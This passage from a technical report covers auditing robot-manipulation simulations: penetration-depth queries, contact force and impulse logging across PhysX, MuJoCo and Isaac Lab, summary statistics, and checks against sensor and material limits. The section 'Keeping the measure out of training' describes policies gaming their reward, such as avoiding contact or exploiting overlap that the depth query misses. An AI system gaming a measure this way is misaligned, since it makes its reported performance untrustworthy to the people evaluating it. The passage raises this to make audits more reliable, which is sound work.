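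The penetration depth reported by the engine is still worth keeping because the solver used it. The auditor needs a measurement independent of the engine to establish whether the objects really overlapped.

### Measuring depth from sampled points

Tang and colleagues wrote such a measurement for IndustReal, where a robot inserts a plug (such as a peg) into a socket. It takes the two meshes and their poses and runs on the graphics processor:

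1. Sample 1,000 points on and inside the plug's mesh.
2. Use the current poses to express these points in the socket's coordinates.
3. For each point, find the closest point on the socket's surface.
4. If the sampled point lies inside the socket's solid material, record the distance between the two as its depth.
5. Return the largest depth, or zero if no point is inside.

Let φ(x) be the signed distance from a point x to the socket's surface, negative inside the material. The result is then

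δ = maxᵢ max(0, −φ(xᵢ)).

The depth measurement doesn't depend on the contact solver, so an auditor can run it after the evaluation on the recorded poses. It should cover every physics step, because a check on the final pose alone would miss an overlap that has already cleared. Checking every step need not be slow. For a separate part of their reward, Tang and colleagues computed signed distances in advance on a fine grid and looked up 1,000 points at every timestep. The same lookup would give depth, at the grid's resolution. Abuelsamen adds that NVIDIA's released benchmark code includes an assembly task that computes the depth at every step.

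Sampling can underestimate the penetration depth but not overestimate it, because the deepest part of the overlap may lie between sample points. A peg 16 mm across and 50 mm long has a surface of about 29 cm², so 1,000 evenly spaced points would be about 1.7 mm apart. On a basket with 1,000 cm² of surface, they would be 10 mm apart, and the corner of a can could penetrate between them undetected. Sampling both objects helps because, if the sampler includes the mesh's vertices, a sharp corner on either object will have its own sample point.

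Thin walls cause a more serious error. A point inside a wall is never farther from the nearest surface than half the wall's thickness. Suppose a finger goes through the 2 mm wall of a cup and sticks out 5 mm on the other side. The engine would have to move the finger back 7 mm to separate them. But the depth measured from the sampled points is at most 1 mm, because points that have come out the far side no longer count as inside, so an alarm set at 2 mm would never go off. For thin objects, the auditor can instead check whether any point has crossed from one side of the wall to the other between steps.

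### Which shape to measure

Both methods depend on the collision geometry. A simulator often wraps an object in a single convex hull, which fills in its hollows. Abuelsamen points out that such a hull can stop a fingertip at a surface the rendered object does not have. The engine then reports contact with almost no overlap, where a real finger would still be in open air.

Simplified shapes can also hide an overlap. D-Grasp, the hand-grasping method whose baseline held a bowl by entanglement, had a reported penetration of zero in its simulator, which used reduced meshes for speed. Its published overlap volume came from placing the original hand mesh and the full-resolution object mesh in the pose from a single frame, with "no physical simulation involved", so Abuelsamen does not count it as a measurement in the physics that the policy ran in. Both figures describe the same grasp, and each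 is correct for the meshes used.

An audit should run the point query twice, once on the collision geometry and once on the detailed mesh. Comparing the first result with the engine's report can reveal false contacts. The second result shows how much the real shapes would have overlapped, which matters more for judging whether the grasp is physically possible. Recording poses rather than only depths allows both measurements to be made from one rollout.

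### Using depth to train a policy

Tang and colleagues developed their query for training rather than auditing. They call the method a simulation-aware policy update. After each episode they take the maximum depth δ and apply two rules to the return, the total reward that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy:

- *Filter:* if δ exceeds 1 mm, leave the episode's return out of the update.
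- *Weight:* otherwise, multiply the return by 1 − tanh(δ/ε), where ε is a chosen depth scale.

An episode without overlap keeps its full return. The weight is 0.54 when the overlap is half of ε, 0.24 when it equals ε, and 0.04 when it is twice ε. A successful insertion with noticeable overlap therefore gets a much lower return than one without overlap.

The 1 mm limit is generous for this task. The clearance between peg and hole was 0.5 to 0.6 mm, so a peg could penetrate the wall by more than the clearance and still pass the filter. The weight discourages overlap below that limit.

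Tang and colleagues trained policies with no rule, with each rule alone and with both, and tested each version in 5,000 simulated episodes. The version with both rules had a success rate of roughly 86%. The other three never exceeded 40% at either the strictest depth limit, which counted successes only below 0.5 mm of overlap, or the loosest, which counted them at any depth.

This is weaker evidence about exploits than it may look. If the ordinary policy had been succeeding through overlap, its success rate should have been high with no depth limit and much lower under a strict one. It was low in both cases, so overlap cannot have produced many successes. The two rules together clearly helped the policy learn the task, but the result does not explain why neither helped much alone.

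### Summarising depth over a rollout

Penetration depths from a rollout with 25,000 physics steps need to be summarized, and the usual statistics measure different things. Let δₜ be the deepest overlap at step t of a rollout with T steps.

- The *maximum* is the largest δₜ.
- The *mean* is the sum of all δₜ divided by T. Some authors divide only by the number of steps with overlap.
- The *share above a threshold* is the fraction of steps in which δₜ exceeds a chosen depth.
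- The *overlap volume* is the volume that both bodies occupy at one moment.
- The *volume per contact area* divides that volume by the area of the overlap as seen along the contact normal, which gives its average thickness.

Here are three invented rollouts of ten steps each. In A, a sharp corner briefly goes deep into a wall. In B, a flat fingertip presses steadily into an object. In C, an edge sinks in and comes out again. The last two columns describe the deepest step, where the contact areas are 6, 100 and 20 mm² for A, B and C.

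| Rollout | Depths (mm) | Maximum | Mean | Share above 2 mm | Volume | Volume per area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 nine times, 8.0 once | 8.0 mm | 0.89 mm | 10% | 16 mm³ | 2.7 mm |
| B | 1.9 ten times | 1.9 mm | 1.9 mm | 0% | 190 mm³ | 1.9 mm |
| C | 0 six times, 2.5 four times | 2.5 mm | 1.0 mm | 40% | 50 mm³ | 2.5 mm |

Rollout A is the worst by maximum depth and by volume per area, B by mean depth and volume, and C by the share above 2 mm. B never crosses the 2 mm threshold, although it is the only rollout in which overlap could be holding the object throughout.

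The best statistic depends on which artifact the auditor is looking for. A single deep step can cause an ejection, so the auditor should check the maximum. One false contact can determine the maximum, but a high percentile would be worse because in a rollout of 25,000 steps, the 99th percentile ignores the 250 deepest. False holding lasts longer and shows up better in the mean or the volume. The mean should cover only the grasp, because adding ninety idle steps to rollout B would reduce it from 1.9 to 0.19 mm.

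Volume is also a better measure for thin walls. A finger 10 mm square that passes straight through a 2 mm wall shares 200 mm³ with it, even though no sampled point is more than 1 mm deep. The auditor can estimate the volume by scattering points evenly through one object and counting those that fall inside the other. For the 16 mm peg above, each of 1,000 points would represent about 10 mm³, so measuring small overlaps takes many more points.

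Published results show the same disagreement. *DexWeave* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that convert recorded human movement into reference poses for a humanoid robot. On a dataset of people handling objects, the GMR method produced overlap in 92% of frames, with a maximum depth of 3.1 cm. The SOMA method produced overlap in only 75% of frames but reached 4.2 cm, so which method is better depends on the measure used. On a dataset of hand grasps, the paper's own method produced overlap in only 0.1% of frames, yet the maximum depth was still 1.3 cm. These figures come from planned poses, so they don't measure how deeply a policy would press the bodies together.

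### What published work reports

Abuelsamen's October 2026 survey shows that researchers rarely make these measurements for policies. Of its 113 papers, 85 do not address penetration and 16 are unclear on whether they do. The remaining 12 address it, which is about 12% of the 97 papers with a clear answer. None of the 113 reports how far the hand sank into the object in the physics simulation used to run its policy.

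Abuelsamen extracted this information with the help of a language model, and checks of other items in the survey had found many values that the first reading missed. To check the penetration result, Abuelsamen reread the full text of 25 randomly chosen papers from the 85, along with any released code, and found no missed measurement. Statistically, up to eight of the 85 papers could still contain one. The survey's search had also missed D-Grasp, the most relevant paper on this point, which Abuelsamen added later. It is therefore safe to say that almost nobody reports penetration, but the claim that nobody does holds only for the papers as Abuelsamen read them.

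Several papers came close to measuring penetration in policy rollouts. TopoRetarget, a method for converting human hand motion, reports the maximum depth and the share of frames above 2 mm for its reference poses, but does not measure again after the policy has run. DexTrack defines a maximum penetration depth but applies it only to its input, and presents its policy's tolerance of "severe hand-object penetrations" as a strength. In a paper on passing objects between hands, the 94% success rate includes episodes in which the object passed through the giver's hand because the simulator failed to resolve the collision.

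Abuelsamen proposes adding one row to a results table to close this gap. The row gives the maximum and mean hand–object penetration depth in each rollout and the fraction of frames above 2 mm, over 100 simulated rollouts. The 2 mm threshold is a convention borrowed from TopoRetarget, not a physical boundary. Authors would also report an interval over rollouts, the density of the sampled points, the threshold, the engine's depenetration settings and at least one rendered rollout.

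One of Abuelsamen's examples shows why that row should include the settings. A set of two-handed grasps succeeded 54% of the time in Isaac Gym. When another group ran the same grasps in MuJoCo with lower friction, about half as many succeeded, and the hands sank more than a centimetre into the objects.

Nobody has yet tried the proposal, and two changes would make it more useful for an audit. The first is to count physics steps rather than frames in the fraction, so that it can capture events lasting a single step. The second is to run more than 100 rollouts, which may be too few to catch rare artifacts. Zhou and colleagues found contact artifacts in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes, and at that rate a sample of 100 would contain none about 60% of the time.

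### Keeping the measure out of training

Abuelsamen's row also requires that the code that measures depth was never used in the policy's reward or in the rule for ending an episode. A policy trained on a measure learns to score well on it, and it can do so without having the property the measure was meant to capture. Abuelsamen's example is PhysHOI, a method that rewards a simulated body for imitating recorded movements. Touching an object disturbs the imitation, so the policy could maximise that reward by never touching the object. PhysHOI needed a separate reward term for contact to prevent this. A penalty on overlap has a similar weakness, since a hand that stays away from the object gets a perfect depth score.

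A depth penalty can also train a policy to exploit overlap that the depth query misses or underestimates. If the query samples 1,000 points on the plug, the penalty misses any overlap between those points. If a wall is 2 mm thick, pushing right through it adds no more penalty than a 1 mm overlap. A policy that learned to exploit either flaw would still get a good depth score.

IndustReal evaluated its policies with the same depth measure used to train its best version, so the steady success rate under strict limits is not independent evidence of clean contact. A different kind of evidence comes from tests on a real robot, where parts cannot overlap. Policies from the system succeeded in 83 to 99% of 600 trials there.

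The remedy is to train with one measure and evaluate with another. At a minimum, the evaluation should use new sample points, but any set of sample points has the same thin-wall problem. A measure that fails in different ways is better, such as overlap volume on the detailed meshes when training used point depth on the collision geometry. The evaluation measure should also stay out of model selection. A team that trains twenty policies and publishes the one with the lowest depth score has optimised that score, even if the reward never included it.

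## Measuring contact force and impulse

An audit needs contact force and impulse as well as penetration depth. Force and impulse help explain why an object flew off or stayed in the hand, and logging them adds little overhead because the solver has already computed both. However, simulators report them in different forms, and an auditor who confuses these forms can be wrong by a factor of eight or miss a 30 N grip altogether.

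### What each simulator reports

For each contact point, PhysX reports a position, a separation, a normal pointing from the second shape to the first, and an impulse vector. Dividing the impulse by the time step gives a force, according to NVIDIA's *PxContactPairPoint*. SAPIEN returns the same values, with the impulse acting on the first body of the pair, so an auditor adding up the load on one body has to reverse the sign wherever that body comes second. ManiSkill, a suite of simulated tasks, provides a precomputed force for each pair of bodies, according to its *Advanced Features*. It uses this force to check that both fingers touch an object.

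MuJoCo's mj_contactForce function returns six numbers per contact, three for force and three for torque, in a coordinate frame fixed to the contact. *Clarification on Why cfrc_ext Remains Zero Despite Nonzero Contact Forces*, a question on GitHub, describes the function this way and reports that MuJoCo's array of external forces on each body stayed at zero while individual contacts carried force, so a zero in that array doesn't prove that nothing touched the body.

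According to *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.contact_sensor.contact_sensor_data*, Isaac Lab's net_forces_w output is the sum of the normal forces on each body and excludes tangential forces. A second output, force_matrix_w, gives the normal force between one body and a chosen set of objects, but it works only if the sensor covers a single body. In an example from Isaac Lab's *Contact Sensor*, a sensor on both hind feet of a four-legged robot returns a net force for each foot but no force matrix. Auditing a grasp therefore requires one sensor per fingertip, each filtered to the grasped object.

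| Output | Quantity | Summed over | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX and SAPIEN contact points | Impulse vector | Nothing, one value per point | Possibly friction |
| Isaac Lab net_forces_w | Force vector | All contacts on one body | Friction, and which object pushed |
| Isaac Lab force_matrix_w | Force vector | Contacts between one body and one object | Friction |
| MuJoCo mj_contactForce | Force and torque vectors | Nothing, one value per contact | Which body it acts on, unless logged too |
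| MuJoCo touch sensor | Normal force as one number | All contacts in a zone | Friction and direction |
| MuJoCo force sensor | Force vector | Everything passing between a body and its parent | The individual contacts |

The descriptions of the two MuJoCo sensors come from robotblockset, a Python library that wraps the engine.

### Checking for missing friction

When a gripper holds a mug from the sides, the normal forces are horizontal and friction carries the weight, so a record of normal forces alone would omit the force that holds the mug up.

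Sources disagree about whether the impulse reported at a PhysX contact point includes friction. SAPIEN describes the normal as the direction of the impulse, which would exclude any tangential component. A reply in *Problems about contact sensor*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, warns that the two directions may differ. Another thread there, *How to read contact sensor readings*, includes a user's raw readings. In every complete row, the impulse is exactly parallel to the normal, so those values contain no friction.

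An auditor can settle the matter for any free object from its recorded velocity. Over one physics step, the contact impulses on the object must satisfy

ΣJ = m (v⁺ − v⁻) − m g Δt,

where v⁻ and v⁺ are the velocity vectors before and after the step and g is the gravity vector. For a 300 g mug held still, the right side is an upward force of 2.9 N times Δt. If the reported impulses add up to zero instead, the missing part is friction. The same check also exposes a contact that the recorder failed to save.

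### Converting between force and impulse

To convert an impulse J to a force, divide it by the interval Δt in which the engine accumulated it (F = J/Δt). In *How to get actual physics delta-time*, a thread on the Unreal Engine forum, a user expects 980 N under a 100 kg ball at rest. Only dividing the PhysX impulse by the maximum physics step from the project settings gives that force. The time steps that the engine's callbacks supply give the wrong value.

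Substeps make it easy to divide an impulse by the wrong duration. The settings posted in *Interpenetration of objects and incoherent force measurement with physx engine*, a thread about the older Isaac Gym simulator, divide each 16.7 ms step into eight substeps of 2.1 ms. Another setting determines whether the contact record covers only the last substep or all of them. Dividing one substep's impulse by the full 16.7 ms makes the force eight times too small. A quick test is to rest a 1 kg object on the table before the evaluation and confirm that the force calculated from the impulse is 9.8 N.

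### Opposing forces and shared loads

If two fingers squeeze a mug with 20 N each, the net horizontal force on the mug is zero, and remains zero at 200 N each. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, a benchmark for gentle manipulation, therefore compute two quantities from the fingertip forces F_L and F_R:

F_grip = 2 × min(|F_L,z|, |F_R,z|) and F_applied = −(F_L + F_R),

where z is the direction of the squeeze. When the instruction told their policy to grip "firmly" or "tightly", the average grip force was 32.4 N and the average applied force only 1.5 N. An audit that logged only the net force on the object would have recorded the 1.5 N.

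A wrist sensor has the same limitation, because the two fingers' forces cancel before reaching it. It also misses contacts between objects that the robot isn't touching, such as RoboTwin's can and basket.

*Tacinf* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, also estimates the moment on the object. It redefines grip force as the full contact force, including friction, instead of only the normal component. If two fingers each press with 20 N and carry 10 N of friction, the grip force is 40 N under the old definition and about 45 N under the new one.

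Logging every contact point separately also causes a problem, because the largest force at a single point can change while the object sits still. Suppose a 20 N block rests on the four corners of its square base. The corner forces must add up to 20 N and must not tip the block in either direction, which gives three equations for four unknowns. Forces of 5, 5, 5 and 5 N satisfy them, but so do 10, 0, 10 and 0 N in order around the square, which doubles the largest force.

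The engine returns only one of these solutions. MuJoCo's formulation guarantees a unique answer at each step, as Acosta and colleagues note, but that answer depends on the contact model and need not match how the load is distributed across a real block's corners. PhysX solves iteratively, so how it divides the force among contact points can also depend on when the solver stops. In the forum readings above, three points between the same two bodies carry 22, 42 and 35% of their combined load, although their normals are identical.

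The safer record is the net force and moment for each pair of bodies:

F = ΣFᵢ and M = Σ(rᵢ − r₀) × Fᵢ,

where rᵢ is the position of contact i and r₀ is a fixed reference point, such as the object's centre of mass. Both solutions for the block give F = 20 N and M = 0. MotrixSim's *Contact Sensor* offers this reduction ready-made, replacing all matching contacts with one that has the same net effect.

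The way force is divided between pairs can still be ambiguous. For example, a rigid plank lying across three blocks in a row can divide its weight among them in many ways. The net force for a pair can also miss a squeeze because opposing forces cancel, as when a can is jammed between opposite walls of the same basket. The sum of the normal-force magnitudes is therefore worth saving too. When the contact normals point the same way, this sum equals the net normal force, however the engine splits the load. It is larger only when the contacts push against each other.

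### Impulse for impacts, force for sustained contact

A 1 kg body that hits a wall at 0.5 m/s and stops loses 0.5 N·s of momentum, so the wall must supply that impulse. If the engine stops the body within a single step, the reported force is 0.5 N·s divided by the step length. The last two columns of the table show the same body at rest on a tabletop.

| Physics step | Impact force | Impact impulse | Resting force | Resting impulse per step |
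|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 1,000 N | 0.5 N·s | 9.8 N | 0.005 N·s |
| 2 ms | 250 N | 0.5 N·s | 9.8 N | 0.020 N·s |
| 4 ms | 125 N | 0.5 N·s | 9.8 N | 0.039 N·s |

A real impact lasts for some time while the surfaces deform. If the force rises and falls as half a sine wave over a time τ, its peak is

F_peak = πJ/(2τ),

or about 79 N for a pulse of 10 ms. None of the simulated impact forces estimates this peak, because the step length determines them and the materials do not.

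MuJoCo spreads the impact over many steps. With gravity ignored and the default time constant of 20 ms, its contact equations give a force that starts at about 50 N and falls to zero after 40 ms. The body rebounds at about 0.07 m/s, so the impulse is 0.57 N·s. Stopping the body within one 0.5 ms step would take a peak force 20 times as large, while MuJoCo's impulse is only 14% larger than the impulse of that stop.

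Impulse is therefore steadier for impacts, while force is steadier for sustained contact. To compare impacts in newtons across simulators, an auditor can average the force over a fixed window. In a 20 ms window, the one-step impact averages 25 N at all three step lengths. The log should still contain the impulse of every step, so that the auditor can later compute the average force over any window.

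### Why a force threshold misses light objects

Removing 21.5 mm of overlap in one 4 ms step pushes a can out at about 5.4 m/s. PhysX needs about 13 N to do this to RoboTwin's 10 g can and would need about 670 N for a 500 g can. A 50 N alarm threshold would flag only the heavy can, although both fly out at the same speed. A 10 N threshold would flag both, but it would also flag every ordinary firm grasp.

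Dividing the net impulse on an object by its mass solves this, because the result is the object's change in velocity, which is 5.4 m/s for both cans. The auditor should use the net impulse so that the forces from the two sides of a grip cancel and a firm but steady grasp doesn't trigger an alarm. Velocity alone isn't enough, because an object wedged between two bodies may barely move while both press on it very hard, so the force at each finger needs a separate check.

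### How recent papers summarise force

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes safety evaluation as fragmented. Measures of contact quality are part of the problem. Five papers from 2026 use five different statistics between them, which can rank the same rollouts in different orders.

Three invented rollouts each last 10 s, or 5,000 physics steps of 2 ms, with a normal grip force of 20 N. In "spike", the force jumps to 250 N for one step. In "press", it stays at 60 N for 0.3 s. In "chatter", it alternates between 60 and 20 N at every step for 1 s.

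| Statistic | Spike | Press | Chatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 250 N | 60 N | 60 N |
| Mean of the top 5% | 20.9 N | 44 N | 60 N |
| Peak held for 0.2 s | 20 N | 60 N | 20 N |
| Three consecutive readings over 30 N | No | Yes | No |
| Share of steps over 30 N | 0.02% | 3% | 5% |
| Mean exceedance over 30 N | 0.04 N | 0.9 N | 1.5 N |

Tabero and Tacinf both report the mean of the top 5% of force readings as "maximum transient force". This averages a short spike with lower readings, because the top 5% of a 10 s rollout covers half a second. Both systems sample at 20 Hz, or once every 50 ms, so a force that lasts 2 ms has a 1 in 25 chance of coinciding with a sample. The statistic for "spike" is 43 N if it does and 20 N if it doesn't, so timing alone can make the same behaviour look about twice as rough.

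*Peak held for 0.2 s.* *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a robot arm controlled by a vision-language model, uses this measure in simulation explicitly to exclude brief impact spikes. The measure removes any spike shorter than 100 steps of 2 ms, including every single-step ejection. It also removes chatter if the force keeps dropping between peaks, but false holding would normally last long enough to remain. The published figure is a median over runs, so it can also hide a single run with a very high force. For real robots, the paper reports the median of the ordinary peak, so the simulated and real figures measure different things.

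In *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, which presents a method for adjusting a robot's stiffness during contact, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) stop a run and count it as failed after three consecutive force readings above 30 N. They chose three readings to filter out sensor noise. At 1,000 Hz, the rate at which their controller monitors force, three readings span about 2 ms from first to last, but at 20 Hz they span 100 ms, so the same rule would ignore much longer spikes. The rule can also change the success rate considerably. Under it, the original policies succeeded in 9.86% of runs on average, and the best result on any task was 54%.

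*Share of frames and mean exceedance.* Yuan, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Modulated Dexterity*, a study of a real robot hand, report both. Mean exceedance is

E = (1/T) Σ max(0, Fₜ − F_lim) Δt,

where T is the length of the episode and F_lim is the force limit. The share gives a brief spike almost no weight, however high it is. Mean exceedance takes the height into account but spreads it over the whole episode, so idle time lowers it.

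The share of frames over the force limit and the mean exceedance are most useful together. In the screwdriving test, force exceeded the limit in 0.4% of frames with a stiff controller and 0.3% with the new one, but the mean exceedances were 0.186 N and 0.002 N. Dividing mean exceedance by share suggests that, in the frames over the limit, the stiff controller exceeded it by roughly 45 N and the new one by less than 1 N.

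Multiplying E by T gives the impulse above the limit. For impacts, this impulse depends less on the step size than the other four statistics do. With a 30 N limit, the 1 kg body that stops in one step has an excess impulse of 0.485 N·s at a 0.5 ms step and 0.38 N·s at 4 ms, while the contact force falls from 1,000 N to 125 N. This holds only if the log contains every physics step. Yuan and colleagues logged at 30 Hz, a rate that would miss most single-step events in a simulator.

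Later analysis cannot recover a force spike that a filter or a low sampling rate has removed. One user in the Isaac Gym thread saw readings of about 100 N where 1 to 2 N was plausible, and used a moving median to smooth them out. That may be sensible for a controller's input, but in an audit it could remove evidence of a large impulse. A force of 100 N over a single 2 ms step delivers 0.2 N·s, enough to accelerate a 100 g object from rest to 2 m/s. An audit should keep the unfiltered series and compute its summaries from that.

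### Simulated impulses against real impacts

Acosta and colleagues compared simulated and real motion after impact, but did not measure contact force. Their comparison tests contact impulses indirectly, because these impulses change an object's velocity.

For a body that hits a fixed surface squarely at speed v, the impulse is

J = (1 + e) m v,

where e is the restitution, the fraction of the speed that it keeps when it bounces. The real acrylic cube had a restitution of 0.125. Drake and Bullet made it bounce less than that. Even if they had removed the bounce completely, the impulse of a square hit would have been only 11% too low. A small error can still change the outcome, however. In some tosses, the simulated cube slid instead of bouncing and settled on a different face. All the simulators struggled with several tosses, often ones in which the cube struck the table with an edge or corner.

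The cube bounced more in MuJoCo, but its contacts were softer and longer, with lower peak forces. MuJoCo's average position error was 25.1% of the cube's width, well above the errors of the other two simulators, and no change of settings improved it across all tosses.

Sideways impulses are less certain. A tilt test gave a friction coefficient of 0.18 between the cube and the table, but the values that best reproduced the tosses were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine may need a different coefficient to compensate for effects that its contact model omits. A sideways impulse computed by one of these engines may therefore include this compensation.

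The second test used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues started Drake and MuJoCo just before landing, applied the motor torques measured on the real robot, and compared the simulated and real motion over the next 50 ms. In many landings, both simulators closely followed the vertical speed of the pelvis relative to the feet throughout. This suggests the vertical force was about right both as it built up and in total. The match was worse when the robot landed on the backs of its feet and twisted, possibly because the simulated point contacts could not resist twisting.

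Peak force remains largely untested. A wide range of contact settings reproduced the landings about equally well, and MuJoCo's error hardly changed with contact stiffness. These settings can produce different force peaks, and the motion data can't show which is correct.

The evidence is weakest for PhysX. Acosta and colleagues considered Isaac Gym, which runs on PhysX, but users could not adjust its contact compliance at the time, and without that adjustment its accuracy on their data was "quite poor". The tosses and landings also don't test the impulses that engines use to remove overlap, because real rigid bodies don't overlap and so provide no measurements for comparison.

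## Comparing the record with material and sensor limits

An auditor who has no hardware measurements of the forces that remove overlap can still compare the recorded forces with what a real robot can exert and what real sensors, objects and people can withstand. The table gives examples of these limits. Each applies only under specific conditions, so an audit needs the figures for its own robot and objects.

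| Limit | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque, Franka Panda arm | 87 N·m at joints 1–4, 12 N·m at the wrist joints | Manufacturer's rating |
| Grip force, Franka Hand | 70 N continuous, 140 N maximum | Manufacturer's rating |
| Steady push, Unitree G1 humanoid | 13.5 N standing free, up to 60 N with the other hand braced | Hardware test |
| Wrist force–torque sensor | Commonly tens to hundreds of newtons before the reading saturates | Datasheet of the model |
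| Hen's egg between flat plates | A few tens of newtons | Typical crushing force |
| 6061-T6 aluminium under a steel tip of 5 mm radius | 3.3 N before yield begins | Hertz calculation |
| Person, sustained contact | 65 N on the face, 140 N on the hand, 160 N on the forearm, 220 N on the thigh | ISO/TS 15066 |

### What the robot can exert

LIBERO uses the Panda arm. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for robot policies, also includes the Panda's torque ratings. The largest push a joint can sustain equals its rated torque divided by the distance from the joint to the line of the force. A joint rated at 87 N·m can sustain 145 N at 0.6 m, so the arm could not hold a 200 N push at that distance. It could still exceed 200 N in a collision, because the arm's moving mass supplies the force.

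A gripper's motor limits its squeeze in the same way. If a simulated Franka Hand holds a mug still with 300 N per finger and nothing else touches the mug, the real motor could not supply that force. Either the simulated motor is too strong or the force comes from somewhere else, such as overlap. Comparing the contact force with the simulated motor's output would show which. (The comparison works only for a free object. A mug wedged in a drawer can load the fingers well beyond the motor's rating.)

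Balance may limit how hard a walking robot can push more than motor strength does. In *Brace Yourself*, Zhang, Lehnert and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 press on a surface with one hand. It sustained 13.5 N standing free and up to 60 N when it braced itself with the other hand. The lower figure comes from one conventional controller, and a better one might push harder. But a simulated G1 that pushes steadily with 100 N while standing free is worth checking.

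### What a sensor would register

A force sensor's range is the span of loads within which its readings meet the stated accuracy. Its overload limit is higher, and loads beyond that limit can damage the sensor permanently. Readings saturate between the two, so a 250 N load on a sensor with a 100 N range may do no harm, but the reading will stop near 100 N. Torque has a separate range, which a load on a long tool can exceed before it exceeds the force range. A 60 N force at a fingertip 20 cm from the wrist produces up to 12 N·m of torque at the wrist.

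Tactile fingertips also saturate when their soft layer cannot compress further. Saturation depends on pressure, so a sharp edge can saturate a small area at a total force that would cause no saturation if spread across a flat face.

Bandwidth describes how fast a force can change before the sensor stops following it. For a simple first-order filter with cut-off frequency f_c, a constant force F that lasts for a time Δt produces a peak reading of

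F_read = F (1 − e^(−2π f_c Δt)).

If a spike of 250 N lasts for one 2 ms physics step, a sensor with a 100 Hz cut-off reads at most 179 N, and one with a 10 Hz cut-off reads about 30 N. Sampling can hide even more of the spike. If the sensor with the 100 Hz cut-off outputs only 100 readings per second, the next reading may come 8 ms after the spike ends, when the filtered signal has fallen to about 1 N.

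For a fair comparison with a real sensor, the auditor should apply the sensor's filter and sampling rate to the simulated force. The filtered force is unsuitable for checking overload because the sensor's metal body carries the load before any electronic filter smooths it. The unfiltered spike is also unreliable because its height depends on the simulation's time step. For the overload check, the auditor should instead estimate the real peak from the impulse and a plausible contact duration.

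Fan and colleagues note that real robots estimate one combined force, while the simulator outputs a force for each pair of bodies. Even a perfect wrist sensor would therefore not reproduce the simulator's contact list.

### How far stiff and soft parts deform

Real steel and aluminium do deform where they touch, and Hertz's theory of elastic contact gives the amount. Suppose a force F presses a sphere of radius R against a flat surface. The two materials have stiffnesses E₁ and E₂ (Young's moduli) and Poisson's ratios ν₁ and ν₂, which measure how much they bulge sideways under compression. Their combined stiffness E\* follows from

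1/E\* = (1 − ν₁²)/E₁ + (1 − ν₂²)/E₂.

The radius a of the contact patch, the indentation δ and the peak pressure p₀ are then

a = (3FR / 4E\*)^(1/3), δ = a²/R, p₀ = 3F / (2πa²).

Metal first yields, meaning that it deforms permanently, slightly below the surface. This happens when p₀ reaches about 1.6 times the yield strength Y. Solving for the force gives

F_Y = π³R² (1.6Y)³ / (6E\*²).

For a steel tip of 5 mm radius on 6061-T6 aluminium, typical values are 210 and 69 GPa for the stiffnesses, 0.3 and 0.33 for Poisson's ratios, and 276 MPa for the aluminium's yield strength. E\* is then 58 GPa, and yield begins at 3.3 N, where the contact patch has a radius of 0.06 mm and the indentation is 0.7 micrometres. A visible dent takes far more force, because the yielded region at 3.3 N is tiny and surrounded by elastic metal.

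A simulated overlap of 2 mm between these parts is nearly 3,000 times as deep. Extending the elastic formula to a 1 mm indentation would give a force of about 170,000 N. The aluminium would have yielded long before that, so the figure isn't a prediction, but it rules out ordinary gripping as a cause. At 200 N, the formula gives an indentation of only about 11 micrometres. Millimetres of overlap between stiff parts therefore don't correspond to any real deformation.

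With a thick rubber fingertip pad instead of aluminium (Young's modulus 1 MPa, Poisson's ratio 0.5), the same 3.3 N produces a 0.9 mm indentation, and a 2 mm indentation takes about 11 N. The auditor can compare these values with the simulator's record. If the engine reports 2 mm and 60 N for this pad, the depth is plausible but the force is several times too high. A thin pad on a metal backing is stiffer than the formula predicts, so bench-testing the actual fingertip is better than using a textbook value.

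A single depth limit for all contacts makes little physical sense because some materials compress more than others. Abuelsamen describes a two-handed grasping method, BimanGrasp, that rejects planned grasps with more than 1.5 mm of total penetration. Penetration that deep could be real compression in a soft pad, but it is impossible between metal parts. MuJoCo's default resting depth of about 0.2 mm would fail a strict limit for metal, so the comparison with healthy rollouts is still needed.

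### When household objects break

The force that breaks a household object depends on where and how it is applied. An egg withstands more force between two flat plates than against a sharp edge, and a glass withstands more on its base than on its rim. The best force limit comes from pressing several samples of the real object with the same fingertip until they break.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, took a more general approach. They added a damage model to two simulators, RoboCasa and OmniGibson, which runs on NVIDIA's Omniverse. Each object starts with a health of 100, and so does the robot. At every physics step, the model splits the contact forces on each part into components along the part's acceleration and at right angles to it. It sums the sizes of these components as F∥, which stands for impact, and F⊥, which stands for sustained load. The health lost in that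 step is

damage = Λ × max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − L₀, 0),

where L₀ is a load threshold, α and β weight the two kinds of load, and Λ sets how fast damage accumulates. The health of an object is that of its worst part. (In OmniGibson, OopsieVerse also models damage from heat and liquids.)

The thresholds are hard to compare directly because the weights differ between objects. Dividing L₀ by α or β gives the force at which damage begins if the load is purely impact or purely sustained.

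| Object | Impact | Sustained load | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 15 N | 30 N | 100 |
| Water glass | 50 N | 100 N | 100 |
| Plate | 50 N | 100 N | 10 |
| Coffee cup | 150 N | 300 N | 1 |
| Box of crackers | 2,000 N | 250 N | 1 |
| Robot | 7,000 N | 70 N | 0.2 |

Balaji and colleagues set these values by hand and present them as a proxy for unsafe contact, not as measured material limits. A beer bottle has the same threshold as a wineglass, while a wine bottle's threshold is more than three times as high.

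The model handles squeezing well because it adds force magnitudes, so the forces from two opposing fingers do not cancel as they would in a net force. It is less reliable for single-step spikes, since the damage formula does not include step length. If a 150 g wineglass moving at 0.25 m/s stops within one 2 ms physics step, the average force is 19 N and the glass loses all its health. With a 4 ms step, the force is 9 N and the glass is unharmed. Damage from sustained loads also depends on step length. At the default settings, a steady load of 40 N removes one point of health per step, so an object lasts 0.2 s with a 2 ms step and 0.4 s with a 4 ms step.

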